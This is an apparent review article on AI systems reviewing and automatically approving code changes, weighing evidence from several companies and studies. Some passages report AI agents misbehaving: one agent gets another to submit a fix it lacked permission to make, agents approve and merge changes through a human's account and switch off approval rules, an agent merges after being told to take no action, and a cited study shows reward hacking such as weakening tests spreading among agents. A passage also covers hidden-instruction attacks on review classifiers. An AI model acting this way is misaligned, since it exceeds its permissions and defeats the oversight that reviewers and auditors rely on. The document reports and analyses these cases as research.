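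An AI reviewer checks every pull request against the list, and authors can't declare their own work low-risk. The AI gives the approval, but a person, usually the author, still has to merge the change. Ona also treats a switch to a different AI model as a policy change that needs a manager's approval.

The 1,000-line limit is generous, given that the median change in the Google study had 24 lines. Ona decided to trust the AI partly because engineers accepted 88% of its comments. That acceptance rate measures how often the comments were useful but doesn't account for problems the AI missed.

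Median time to first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, and the number of merged pull requests rose from 1,316 to 4,149 over four weeks. Stark also reports that weekly deployments tripled, but those figures are the merge totals divided by four, so they are not a separate result. Ona changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time, and its engineers began writing smaller pull requests, which alone would raise the number merged. Stark gives no revert or incident figures, so the results don't show whether approval stayed safe as it got faster.

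Duolingo, the language-learning company, combined a risk-assessment bot with training for its engineers. In *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI*, Deitke (2026) reports that the time to merge a pull request fell from 18 to 12 hours without a rise in defects. Training might help engineers recognize when to ask for a review that the bot doesn't require.

PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine learning library, has adapted RADAR for its own code. PyTorch (2026) announced the plan in May and limited it to maintainers who could already approve changes to the affected files. It said the plan would remove delays for changes that were easy to review, without relaxing its standard for merging. At that time, it accepted no unreviewed AI-generated code in its main repository. The system, called GreenLight, was in use by November, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream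 with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

Only maintainers qualify for the exemption, so every exempt author is someone the project already trusts to judge other people's changes to that code. However, no second person reviews the exempt changes. PyTorch also applies the method to open-source code, which RADAR excludes within Meta.

Other teams no longer need to build such a system themselves. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced automatic approval as a setting that administrators can switch on. *Policy-based auto-approval*, from the consultancy VirtusLab, recommends that teams aim to approve more than 60% of changes automatically. It warns that teams far above this target may be defining low risk too loosely, but the target also gives teams below it a reason to loosen their definition.

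### The case that review was catching little

Vercel found that people had approved over half of its pull requests without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. It concluded that mandatory review was "already theater", so the exemption had removed very little protection. Ona reached a similar view after recording for two weeks which pull requests their human reviewer only approved.

Silent approvals can follow a careful reading, so they are weaker evidence than Vercel suggests. Vercel now exempts LOW changes from review, but its data show that reviewers commented on 30% of the ones they chose to review and requested corrections on 0.9% of LOW changes. If the 0.9% rate applied to the 671 LOW changes merged without review, reviewers would have sent back about six of them, none of which appear in the revert count.

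Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* repeats another argument, made by Intercom, that all of the company's past outages came from changes a person had approved. This proves only that human review is imperfect, because when people approve every change, any outage must come from an approved one.

A better argument for exemptions is that they free reviewers for the changes that need them. At Vercel, the average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and large HIGH changes got their first review after 9.0 hours instead of 24.7. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of HIGH changes, up from 6.3%. Some of that increase may come from the warning the classifier posts on each HIGH change, and a team could add that warning without exempting anything.

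Reviewers rubber-stamped HIGH changes almost as often as before (11.9%, compared with 12.4%), even though their workload had fallen by more than half, so overload evidently isn't the only reason people approve changes too easily. In the only incident during the experiment that led to a rollback, the classifier had correctly labeled the change HIGH, and a person had reviewed and approved it.

In *Claude Approvals*, the software engineer Mawer (2026) argues that a classifier should be able to add reviewers but never remove them. A mistaken label would then waste some time, but it could not let a dangerous change through unread. However, most teams want a classifier to shorten the review queue, and this approach would not do that.

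### What revert rates miss

Engineers revert a change when they notice that it has broken something. A security flaw may break nothing for months, until someone exploits it. The fault behind the CrowdStrike outage also went unnoticed for months. Revert rates over a few weeks therefore provide very little evidence about the faults that organizations most want to prevent.

Vercel's classifier labeled 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as HIGH risk. The remaining 7 to 8% could merge without review unless they touched files with required owners. Many of these may have been harmless, but Vercel meant to keep both categories under human review.

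An attacker could also try to fool the classifier by hiding instructions in the code it reads. Vercel removes invisible characters, tests three such attacks whenever it deploys the system, and never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors. It says the worst a successful attack could achieve is automatic approval of one low-risk pull request. But an attacker would be trying to get a dangerous change labeled low-risk, so a successful attack could get a dangerous change approved automatically. Mawer points to a related gap in the permissive starter policy for Claude Approvals, Anthropic's tool for approving pull requests. The policy doesn't protect the files that contain instructions for a team's agents, so an unreviewed edit there could affect many later changes.

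Code can also deteriorate without anyone reverting it. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026), a maintainer of the open-source database query engine Apache DataFusion, reports still seeing a lot of AI-generated code that works but solves the wrong problem or treats a symptom rather than the cause. Such a change passes its tests and gives nobody a reason to revert it. The harm comes later, when the original problem returns or developers have to work around the patch. Adams and colleagues also acknowledge that engineers may fix a regression (a feature broken by a change) without recording an incident.

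Measuring this would take a longer study. A company could follow exempted and reviewed changes with similar risk scores for a year and count how often developers had to rewrite each kind. Neither Meta nor Vercel reports such a comparison.

Exemptions also reduce how much developers learn about each other's code. At Vercel, some teams kept reviewing LOW changes for this reason, and 43% of those changes still got a voluntary review. However, reviewing a change does not guarantee that the reviewer learns from it. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Lamb describes writing review comments, getting what look like unedited AI replies within minutes, and learning little from the exchange.

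PyTorch's rules require authors to read every line of AI-generated code they submit, so at least one person should know what each of those changes does. RADAR may merge a change from a RACER runbook without anyone knowing what it does. This matters little when the change removes an unused function, and Adams and colleagues judge that the gain in speed currently justifies the loss of shared knowledge, because the exempted changes differ from those that people usually review. They add that this may stop being true as RADAR covers more of Meta's code.

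## AI reviewers in place of human reviewers

Companies such as Meta use risk scores to decide which changes need no human reviewer. Other teams have an AI reviewer check every change and count its approval as they would a colleague's. Many companies combine the two methods and accept AI approval only for changes they consider low-risk. When an AI system replaces the human reviewer, it matters how well it finds faults, particularly in code that the same model wrote.

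### OpenAI's product team

In August 2025, three engineers at OpenAI began building an internal product with a rule that people would write none of the code. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote everything, including the tests. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that five months later the team had grown to seven engineers and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and the codebase held about a million lines.

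An engineer starts a change by describing a task. Codex writes the code, reviews it, requests further reviews from other agents and revises until all of them approve. People may review a pull request, but the team doesn't require it, so the only required separation of duties is between agents. Codex often merges its own pull requests, which means the agent that wrote a change can also collect the approvals and put the change into the product.

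A million lines from 1,500 pull requests comes to nearly 670 lines each. At the average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, engineers who wanted to read all their agents' work would have had to read over 2,300 lines a day.

The team also keeps few checks that can block a merge. If a test gives erratic results, the team often deals with it in a later run rather than hold up the change. It relies instead on software that enforces strict rules about how the parts of the program may depend on each other. Codex can start its own copy of the product, operate it through a browser and record a video of a bug before and after the fix, which is more evidence than most teams give their human reviewers.

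Lopopolo's argument for this arrangement is that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". In simple terms, reviewing a change before merging it is worthwhile only if

p × r × C > W

where p is the chance that the change is faulty, r is the chance that the reviewer notices, C is the extra cost of a fault that escapes, and W is the cost of reading and waiting. Agents reduce C because they can write a fix in minutes, and they increase W because so many changes compete for each reviewer's time.

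Lopopolo adds that the approach would be irresponsible in a team with low output. But C also includes the harm a fault does before anyone fixes it, which high output does not reduce. This product had hundreds of internal users and some outside testers, who could put up with a broken feature. CrowdStrike reverted its faulty update in 78 minutes, but the update still caused a disaster. The argument is convincing for an internal trial product, but much less so for software that handles payments.

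Engineers on the OpenAI team used to spend every Friday cleaning up after Codex, which copied whatever patterns it found in the codebase, including bad ones. They have since written their standards into the codebase and scheduled agents to find violations and submit repairs. Lopopolo says a person can review most of these repairs in under a minute, but he gives no revert, defect or incident figures for the product. He warns that the results may not carry over to teams that haven't made a similar investment, and that nobody yet knows how coherent a codebase like this will remain over several years.

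### Intercom's automatic approvals

Intercom, which had set out to double its productivity, lets AI approve changes to software its customers depend on. According to its *AI is approving our pull requests*, published in April 2026, over 19% of pull requests in its two main codebases merge with no human reviewer, and agents do most of the work on over 93%.

Intercom divides each review among several agents, including one that checks that the code matches its description, one that looks for logical errors, and one that looks for safety problems. The agents also trace how the rest of the program uses the changed code. In a test on old pull requests, the system flagged a one-line change in wording. Intercom's engineers thought the flag was a mistake until they found that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the codebase.

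The system won't approve large changes, and engineers can always ask for a human review. It evaluates 60% of pull requests and approves about a third of those, so its review is more than a formality. Whoever ships a change must still watch it go live and be ready to roll it back.

Intercom's engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to the backend, which runs on the company's servers, and 5.39% of human-written ones. For the frontend, which users see, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. Intercom presents these figures as evidence for its automated pipeline, but they compare AI and human authors rather than AI and human reviewers. If agents produced 93% of pull requests and AI alone approved 19%, people must have approved about four-fifths of the agents' work. The low revert rates may therefore come mostly from AI-written code that a person approved.

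The human-written changes are also an unusual comparison group, because once agents do nearly everything, people probably keep the awkward jobs for themselves, and those are more likely to go wrong.

There is less direct evidence on AI approval. In a pilot of just over 100 AI-approved pull requests, engineers reverted none. At the 0.53% revert rate of AI-written backend code, 100 such pull requests would contain no reverts 59% of the time. By the rule of three, the pilot can't rule out a revert rate of 3%. In the first four weeks of wider use, Claude wrote another 497 changes that merged with only AI approval, but Intercom gives no separate revert rate for them.

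At Intercom, downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled, so downtime per deployment fell by about two-thirds. This suggests that shipping faster doesn't have to cause more outages. But the figures cover all changes, whether AI or a human approved them. Intercom labels and logs each AI approval, so it could publish a more useful comparison of AI-approved and human-approved changes of similar size.

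### How engineers respond

Several smaller companies have built similar systems. Rewind requires only an AI review for a limited set of low-risk changes. Customer.io's system approves changes within set thresholds and passes the rest to people, as the company describes in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*.

Other companies announce the change to their engineers. In Atomic Object's *Here’s What I’m Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, a developer at a software consultancy describes the team's reaction after a client made an AI tool's approval sufficient for any merge. Some of the team looked forward to working faster. Others feared that poor AI-written code would get in unchecked, or that the team would miss requirements once colleagues no longer ran each other's code. The developer, who had enjoyed reviewing and learned a lot from it, was more worried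 than excited.

The team quickly agreed on some limits. Everyone still gets a notification of every pull request. Changes to data models and to the interfaces that other programs use always get a human review, because they are the hardest to undo. For other significant changes, the author decides whether to wait for a human review, although the author is the person who most wants to finish and is least likely to see what is wrong with the change. The team's automated tests were also incomplete and unreliable, so the client had dropped the human check before its replacement was ready. The account dates from less than a week after the announcement, too early to show any effect on quality.

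Assembled, which sells customer-support software, introduced AI approval more carefully. According to John Wang's *Code review bottlenecks* (2026), a small group of engineers tried the system first, while the team in charge of it reviewed every pull request and compared its own judgment with the system's. The company concluded that the initial rules were much too strict and loosened them, partly because some restrictions added little safety and partly because engineers would stop using a system that rejected so much of their work. Only the first of these reasons concerns safety, and the comparison could support it.

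Engineers then shaped their pull requests to fit the rules by attaching more test evidence and splitting large changes into smaller ones, both of which Assembled wanted. But if the rules were loose, the same incentive would lead engineers to seek AI approval for work that would fail a careful review. Assembled therefore tracks how often each engineer requests and receives AI approval.

In the three weeks after the full launch, AI approved 43% of merged changes. Merges rose to 2.4 times their level before coding agents. If both figures describe the same weeks, people were still approving about 1.4 times as many changes as they used to. The revert rate stayed at 0.8%, and bug reports fell by 27%, though Wang cautions that many bugs take longer than this to surface.

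### How Anthropic's limits moved

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) introduced a product in which a group of Claude agents reviews each pull request. Anthropic was already running it on nearly all its own changes. The company wrote that the product "won't approve PRs — that's still a human call".

By July, that was no longer true of all the company's work. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu said that named owners still reviewed every critical change to the core of the product, but Claude alone reviewed some changes to its "outer layers". The team had started with human review of everything, then dropped it for particular files once Claude was catching, in Wu's words, "100% of the issues there". This process had taken more than six months, so it probably began before the March announcement.

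*How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, a post that was online by August, covers the whole company. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, writes in it that the company reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code". Some entire codebases still require human approval. Clinton also writes that engineers own the "final approval" of changes, which is hard to reconcile with limiting human review to such code unless engineers no longer have to read the code they approve.

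In October, Qing Wang and two colleagues described the current system for Claude Code. Claude runs the tests before anyone submits a change, and a second agent that hasn't seen the work in progress examines the result. After submission, agents look for bugs, others vote on whether each finding is real, and a separate review covers security. A classifier then decides whether the change needs zero, one or two human approvers. Some files always need a human approver. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) lists billing and the program's automatic updater among them, and notes that an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

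These statements differ in scope, so they do not show a single rule loosening over time. The March sentence describes a product, Clinton describes the company, and the October post covers only Claude Code's own repositories. The July and October accounts, however, concern the same team. In July, Wu said Claude's review was enough for some files, and by October a classifier was setting the number of human approvers for each change.

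Anthropic has given customers more cautious defaults than the Claude Code team's own practice. In August, its documentation still described Code Review's findings as comments that "don't approve or block your PR". Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* tells customers to require a code owner's approval. The difference is reasonable if the Claude Code team has better tests and faster rollback than most customers, but a customer who copies the team's practice without them would take a larger risk. Anthropic also offers Claude Approvals, which, unlike Code Review, approves pull requests.

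The Claude Code team's relaxation of review doesn't look like drift, since the team announced its goal and the results that would count against it. But Wu's standard of catching "100% of the issues" is harder to check once people stop reading the files. While they still read them, they find some of the issues that Claude misses. Afterward, nobody finds those issues until something breaks, so the apparent success rate can stay at 100% while the real one falls. Anthropic has people check a sample of automatic approvals, which should help reveal missed issues.

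The team also adds changes that caused incidents to a test set and checks that each new version of the reviewer performs well on it. This should prevent old failures from recurring, but is less useful for catching new kinds. The 40% fall in the share of changes reverted is also inconclusive. Like Meta's combined figures, it could hide worse results for one group of changes, and part of the fall could be due to the models improving over the same months.

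Google DeepMind has described a development process with much more human involvement. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that about 88% of DeepMind's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's tiers, because a person can steer a change without reviewing it. For example, OpenAI's product engineers steer Codex with every prompt but may never read the code it returns.

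### Approval as a setting in Copilot

Until September 2026, GitHub's Copilot could only comment on a pull request. That month, GitHub introduced an automatic approval setting that lets Copilot's approval count toward the number a repository requires. If a repository requires only one approval, a change can merge with no human reviewer.

GitHub was fairly cautious with the feature. It is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files, such as documentation. If the author adds code after Copilot approves, the approval lapses and Copilot has to review the change again. However, even where the feature is off, every Copilot review now includes a judgment on whether the pull request is ready to approve, so human reviewers may see Copilot's judgment before forming their own.

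A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to changes written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* that GitHub also removed a limit of 300 files and 20,000 lines per review. With the approval setting on, it seems Copilot could write a very large change and be the only reviewer to approve it.

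Smith's main concern is accountability, since nobody can discipline Copilot when a change it approved causes an outage. In practice, responsibility would fall on the author of the change or on the administrator who turned the setting on. A team should decide which one before the first failure.

### How many faults AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer can miss real faults, which lowers its recall (the share of real faults it finds), or report false ones, which lowers its precision (the share of its findings that are correct). Precision is essential for a reviewer that only comments, because developers soon ignore a tool that wastes their time. Recall matters more for a reviewer that approves work, because there may be no other reviewer to look at what it missed.

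Companies mostly publish figures about precision. Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of Code Review's findings as incorrect, and the share of the company's pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the tool. The tool evidently finds many things that people had not been pointing out, but neither figure measures how many faults it misses.

Clinton gives a figure closer to recall. Anthropic estimated that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. This is a hard test, because all of those bugs had escaped the checks in use at the time. Still, about two-thirds would probably escape again, which suggests that Wu's figure of 100% reflects easy files.

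OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall when it trained a reviewer for Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, judge the value of a possible comment roughly as follows:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose an AI reviewer sees a 30% chance of a bug that would take an hour to fix later. A developer would need 15 minutes to check the comment, and a false alarm would waste another 10. The expected value of commenting is 0.3 × 60 − 15 − 0.7 × 10, or −4 minutes, so the reviewer should stay silent. That is sensible when it assists a human reviewer. But a team that treats its silence as approval would accept a change with a 30% chance of a bug, which is far too high. An AI reviewer that approves changes needs a different threshold from one that comments on them.

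Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee. They call the AI reviewer a support tool and "not a replacement for careful judgment". Their post appeared in December 2025, when OpenAI's product team was several months into its experiment. Both accounts come from OpenAI, but the warning was for Codex users in general, while the experiment involved one unusual codebase.

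*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury et al., 2026) seems at first to offer stronger evidence against AI reviewers. The study covered 3,109 pull requests to open-source projects, drawn from a collection of work by coding agents. Among those with comments but no formal decision, developers merged 45% of the 281 reviewed only by AI and 68% of the 1,176 reviewed only by people.

However, the merge rate is a weak measure of review quality because it falls both when a reviewer stops a bad change and when no maintainer looks at a good one. Pull requests with only AI comments may be the ones that no maintainer cared about. This is consistent with the data, since 20% of them were still open, compared with 10% of those that people had reviewed. None of the AI reviewers in the study could approve a change on its own, so the study doesn't test AI approval.

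Chowdhury and Ferdous also looked at the 98 AI-reviewed pull requests that developers closed without merging. In 60% of these, fewer than about a third of the comments were about serious problems such as crashes, security or design flaws. They conclude that unhelpful comments contributed to the failures. But they didn't examine the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as unhelpful, and they identified serious comments partly by keyword. The finding is therefore better evidence that AI reviewers made many unhelpful comments than that those comments contributed to the failures. The data also predate the 2026 models that the companies above rely on.

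### Why author and reviewer can miss the same fault

A colleague who reviews code may know something the author did not. When a model reviews its own code, the author and reviewer have the same training. If the author misses that a payment may have gone through even though the request timed out, the reviewer may miss it too. Both also read the same task description and project instructions, so a mistake there can mislead both.

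Adding more AI reviewers helps less when they share the same blind spots. Suppose a single AI reviewer misses 20% of faults. If three reviewers make mistakes independently, all three miss the same fault only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the time. Now suppose the model can never detect half of the faults it misses, or 10% of all faults. Three copies of the model would together miss just over 10% of faults, and a hundred copies would still miss 10%.

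In Claude Code's review process, agents vote to discard false findings before anyone sees them. If one agent finds a real bug that the model usually misunderstands, the others may wrongly vote to discard it.

Clinton argues that Anthropic's review agents "do not share biases and blindspots" because each has a narrow task. Separate tasks and contexts help because a security reviewer doesn't have to split its attention between security and style, and a reviewer that hasn't seen the author's reasoning is less likely to accept it. But narrowing a reviewer's task doesn't give it knowledge that the underlying model lacks.

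OpenAI's tests give some support to the concern. Codex and its reviewer use the same underlying model, and Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer caught fewer known bugs in Codex's code than in human-written code. The gap widened when the reviewer had less computation. Shared blind spots could explain this result, but so could Codex fixing its obvious mistakes before submission and leaving only difficult ones. The difference was smaller in ordinary use, where authors changed their code in response to 46% of comments on Codex's pull requests and 53% of comments on people's. The researchers took this to mean that the reviewer was still similarly effective on both kinds of code.

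The software developer who blogs as paddo tried having models from OpenAI, Google or xAI review changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of 51 cases, the added model found at least one serious bug. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment request timed out, and a second let a user read another user's files.

These numbers are rough, as paddo says. One troublesome pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 cases, and some bugs entered the code between the two reviews. Claude also judged which findings were real and rejected about a quarter. The bigger problem is that paddo did not have Claude review the same changes a second time, and a second review by any model might have found more.

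paddo's repeated coding tests are more persuasive on this point. One Claude model failed the same two tests in all four attempts at a task, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. An OpenAI model repeatedly dropped the same instruction on another task. Errors this consistent are unlikely to disappear when a team runs the same model again. A different model won't always help either, since no model from any company passed one of the tasks.

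Assembled already uses AI reviewers from two companies, Codex and Claude Code, and Wang reports that together they catch bugs better than either does alone. But a third agent makes the final decision, and it runs on the same OpenAI model as one of the reviewers. If that agent dismisses a correct warning from Claude Code, the benefit of having a second company's reviewer is lost.

More rounds of review don't necessarily settle a disagreement. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request at Anthropic that went through more than fifty rounds of AI review overnight. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and tells the author to rethink the change. paddo had no such limit and suspected that some of the refund bugs in the troublesome pull request came from fixes made in earlier rounds.

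### Agents that cooperate or copy shortcuts

AI agents can share blind spots by accident, but they can also work together to get around a check. Clinton describes a case at Anthropic after a model upgrade. An agent that investigated incidents had no permission to change the live system, so it messaged another Claude agent on Slack and asked it to submit the fix. A human review stopped the change. An AI reviewer might have stopped it too, but the case shows that two agents with separate permissions aren't automatically a check on each other. Anthropic now considers an agent's access to other agents when it sets limits on what the agent can do.

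Agents can also learn to cheat from work that a reviewer accepts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The cheating carried over to new tasks.

Vaid did not test code review, where the rates may be very different. But a codebase is full of accepted work, and Lopopolo found that Codex copies the patterns it sees. If an AI reviewer approves a change that weakens a test until it passes, later agents may treat this as the normal way to fix a failing test. Stricter review would keep that example out of the codebase, but it might not be enough where agents can see each other's rejected work, because rejecting the cheat in Vaid's experiments did little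 to stop it from spreading.

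## Approvals recorded without a human check

Human review can disappear while the rule requiring it stays in force. Reviewers may approve changes they haven't read, or an AI agent may submit an approval through a person's account. In both cases, the project's history can look the same as it did when people read the code, which makes the problem hard to measure. When a company instead exempts changes from human review or lets an AI system approve them, others can examine that decision.

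### Agent-written changes in public projects

The largest counts come from public projects on GitHub. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had written for fairly popular projects. It found no recorded review for 61% of them. AI agents alone reviewed another 23%, and people helped review the remaining 16%.

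Those figures don't show how the same projects treat changes written by people. For that, Duma and colleagues turned to the projects for which they had both kinds:

| | Agent-written (9,616) | Human-written (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| Any human participation in review | 30% | 31% |
| Of reviewed changes: only people reviewed | 8% | 25% |
| Of reviewed changes: people and AI reviewed | 34% | 22% |
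| Of reviewed changes: only AI reviewed | 58% | 53% |

In these projects, agents' work received slightly more review than people's work. Human reviewers took part about as often for both, but they rarely reviewed agents' work without an AI reviewer also taking part.

The 61% figure depends heavily on which projects use agents. In the projects missing from the table, about 74% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 29% in the projects it covers. The table gives a better idea of what difference an agent author makes because it compares changes from the same set of projects, but Duma and colleagues did not control for the size or difficulty of the changes.

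Review rates also differ by tool. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) analyzed 29,585 pull requests from the same collection, mostly from mid-2025. OpenAI's tool produced 70% of them, and 76.5% of those finished without a recorded review phase, while 90% of the pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent entered review. But in 34 projects that used both tools, the difference partly reversed, so the projects' own rules and habits probably explain much of the difference.

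Someone may have checked a change even if no review was recorded. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without review comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer had read every line and approved it silently. The person who gave the agent its task may also have read the code before submitting it. The collection doesn't include the projects' branch-protection settings, so a missing review doesn't prove that anyone broke a rule.

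A recorded review can be equally misleading. On agent-written pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. People wrote about 0.43 comments per agent-written pull request and 0.74 per human-written one, excluding these and other commands to automated tools. The remaining comments still include "lgtm" and "thanks". So although the participation rates in the table are nearly equal, people said less about the code when an agent wrote it.

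Reviews can also become less thorough while remaining as frequent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) tracked open-source projects at 224 organizations that work on AI. In early 2024, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests. In mid-2026, the share was still about 80% for pull requests with no detectable AI use. It was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with AI use, though this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

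Over the same period, human comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36% of their early 2024 level on changes with AI use and to 46% on other changes. Reviewers may have been reading less closely, but the typical regular contributor was also submitting nearly three times as much code. A reviewer who makes two comments on every change leaves half as many per line when changes double in length.

These figures exclude accounts that submit changes in bulk. The share of those accounts' changes that a human reviewed fell from about half to below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

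### Reviewers who say they have become stricter

Reviewers say they scrutinize AI-written work more than human-written work. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with code-review experience in 31 countries. Of these, 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Even when all automated tests passed, respondents were less willing to accept a change without further explanation if AI had written it. For refactoring that should leave the program's behavior unchanged, 52% would probably accept a human-written change without further explanation, but only 20% would probably accept an AI-written one. For simple cleanup, the figures were 86% for human-written changes and 74% for AI-written ones.

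Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to a reviewer when a change looks finished but nobody has explained its purpose, tested it properly or taken responsibility for it. A polished description used to suggest that the author understood the change, but an agent can now write one for code that its user has never read. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which also reports on 239 reviewers, found that reading the description to understand a change's intent ranked lower among the ways they spent their time when AI had written the change.

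The survey records what reviewers say they would do, which may be stricter than what they do at the end of a long queue. The question about AI-written changes also always came second and asked specifically about human explanation, so the gaps are larger than the effect of AI authorship alone. Many respondents came from open-source projects, where a maintainer can leave a poor pull request waiting more freely than an employee whose teammate needs a change merged.

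Rahman and colleagues also cite behavioral evidence of extra effort. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that conversations had 11.8% more comments when people reviewed code written by agents than when they reviewed human-written code (about 1.97 comments per conversation, compared with 1.76). These counts include the agents' own replies. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to open a separate pull request and later wrote that it couldn't.

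This finding is consistent with the high share of agent-written changes that have no recorded review, because Zhong and colleagues studied only code that someone had commented on. Their sample included 6,519 conversations that people started about agents' code. Reviewers could be having longer discussions about some agent-written changes while nobody looks at most of the others.

### Bashi AI's audit of its own approvals

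Public records rarely show whether a person or an agent submitted an approval. Bashi AI, a London startup whose software analyzes borrowers' confidential financial documents, had the data to determine this. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), by the company's technical lead, describes the results.

Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how a company protects its customers' data. It planned to show the auditor that every change to its main codebase had passed a required test and that someone other than the change's author had approved it. GitHub enforced both conditions.

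Manji, one of three people on the engineering team, ran many Claude Code sessions at the same time. The sessions had no GitHub accounts, so they used Manji's. Some wrote code. One reviewed the other engineers' pull requests, confirmed that the tests had passed and submitted the approval, and another merged the approved changes. GitHub attributed all of this to Manji.

To separate the agents' actions from a person's, Manji searched about 2,200 saved session transcripts for commands that approved or merged changes, then matched them to GitHub's records by time. A hand check of 30 matches found one error. Manji also rechecked whether each merge had an approval and a passing test on the exact version merged, which would expose any merge that GitHub's enforcement had missed.

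From October 3 to October 16, the team merged 263 changes into the main codebase, not counting routine updates by a dependency bot. All 263 met both conditions. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted from Manji's account. 57 of those changes also carried an agent's marker. For these, GitHub's records listed one engineer as approving another's work, although an agent had helped write the code and an agent had filed the approval. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product.

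Manji had decided to approve some of the 71 changes and told an agent to submit those approvals, but had left the other decisions to the agents. Manji kept no record of which were which, so the number of changes that escaped human judgment is unknown. The extent of human review is also uncertain for the other 192 merges. They had approvals from the two engineers' accounts, but one engineer used review agents to read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checked the findings and made the decision.

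Access to Manji's account also let agents switch off the approval rule. On September 29, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change and restored the requirement ten seconds later. Over the next two days, during an emergency security fix, scripts repeatedly suspended enforcement for individual merges. In all, 17 changes entered the main codebase or the live product without prior approval. People or agents approved 13 of them afterward, and nobody approved the other four. On October 1, a script misread the test results and logged four merges as having passed when they had not.

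Another gap appeared after enforcement resumed. On October 14, an engineer approved a chain of eight related pull requests within ten minutes. An agent then merged seven of them into one another in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the next pull request, so the agent merged six with approvals for an earlier version, before their new tests had started. GitHub allowed this because the rule covered only the main codebase and the live product. The combined change got a new approval and a passing test before it entered the main codebase.

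Written instructions were a weak substitute for technical limits. In August, an agent merged two pull requests after Manji had told it to do research and take no action. Software fully enforced only three of the 45 standing corrections that later sessions were supposed to follow.

The study covers one very small company, and the period of strict enforcement lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to report and manages the two engineers who described how they reviewed. Claude helped with the analysis and the writing, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. Still, the main finding reflects badly on Manji, and the transcripts support it directly. Any agent that uses a developer's login can create the same ambiguity.

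Manji recommends separate accounts for agents and a rule that counts only people's approvals. Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI had made neither change. It planned to make both before the audit and to tell the auditor about the approvals agents had submitted.

The problem extends beyond code. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents often record their own approvals, and that even a genuine confirmation from a person doesn't show what that person understood. However, a merge by an automated account can still have had human review. Chung and Hassan found 54 such merges, and a person had reviewed the change beforehand in 33 of them.

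### Approving when the AI reviewer is silent

The evidence that people approve whatever an AI reviewer doesn't object to is anecdotal. It rests largely on complaints that Gergely relays without figures. Those complaints also mention careful reviewers who feel overloaded by poor AI-written changes. *Code Review Surrender & Exploitation*, a draft essay by the code-review consultant Greiler, describes reviewers who may still believe in review but can't keep up with the volume.

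People also approved work carelessly before AI reviewers existed. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) describes senior developers who accepted each other's changes immediately to "satisfy the process".

But if people now treat an AI reviewer's silence as clearance, nobody considers the doubtful findings that a tool such as OpenAI's deliberately withholds.

### Signs of rubber-stamping

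A very fast approval is the most obvious warning sign. But the time between submission and approval is mostly waiting, and a change can sit in a queue for two days before a reviewer looks at it for ten seconds. A team needs to know how long the reviewer spent on the code.

Some fast approvals are reasonable. At Bashi AI, a quarter of pull requests lost an approval when the code changed afterward, sometimes only because someone had brought in the latest version of the main codebase. One engineer said that reapproving an otherwise unchanged pull request took "close to zero effort".

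Comments are better evidence of review, because a specific remark about a line suggests that someone read it. The absence of comments is harder to interpret, and half of Vercel's approvals had none.

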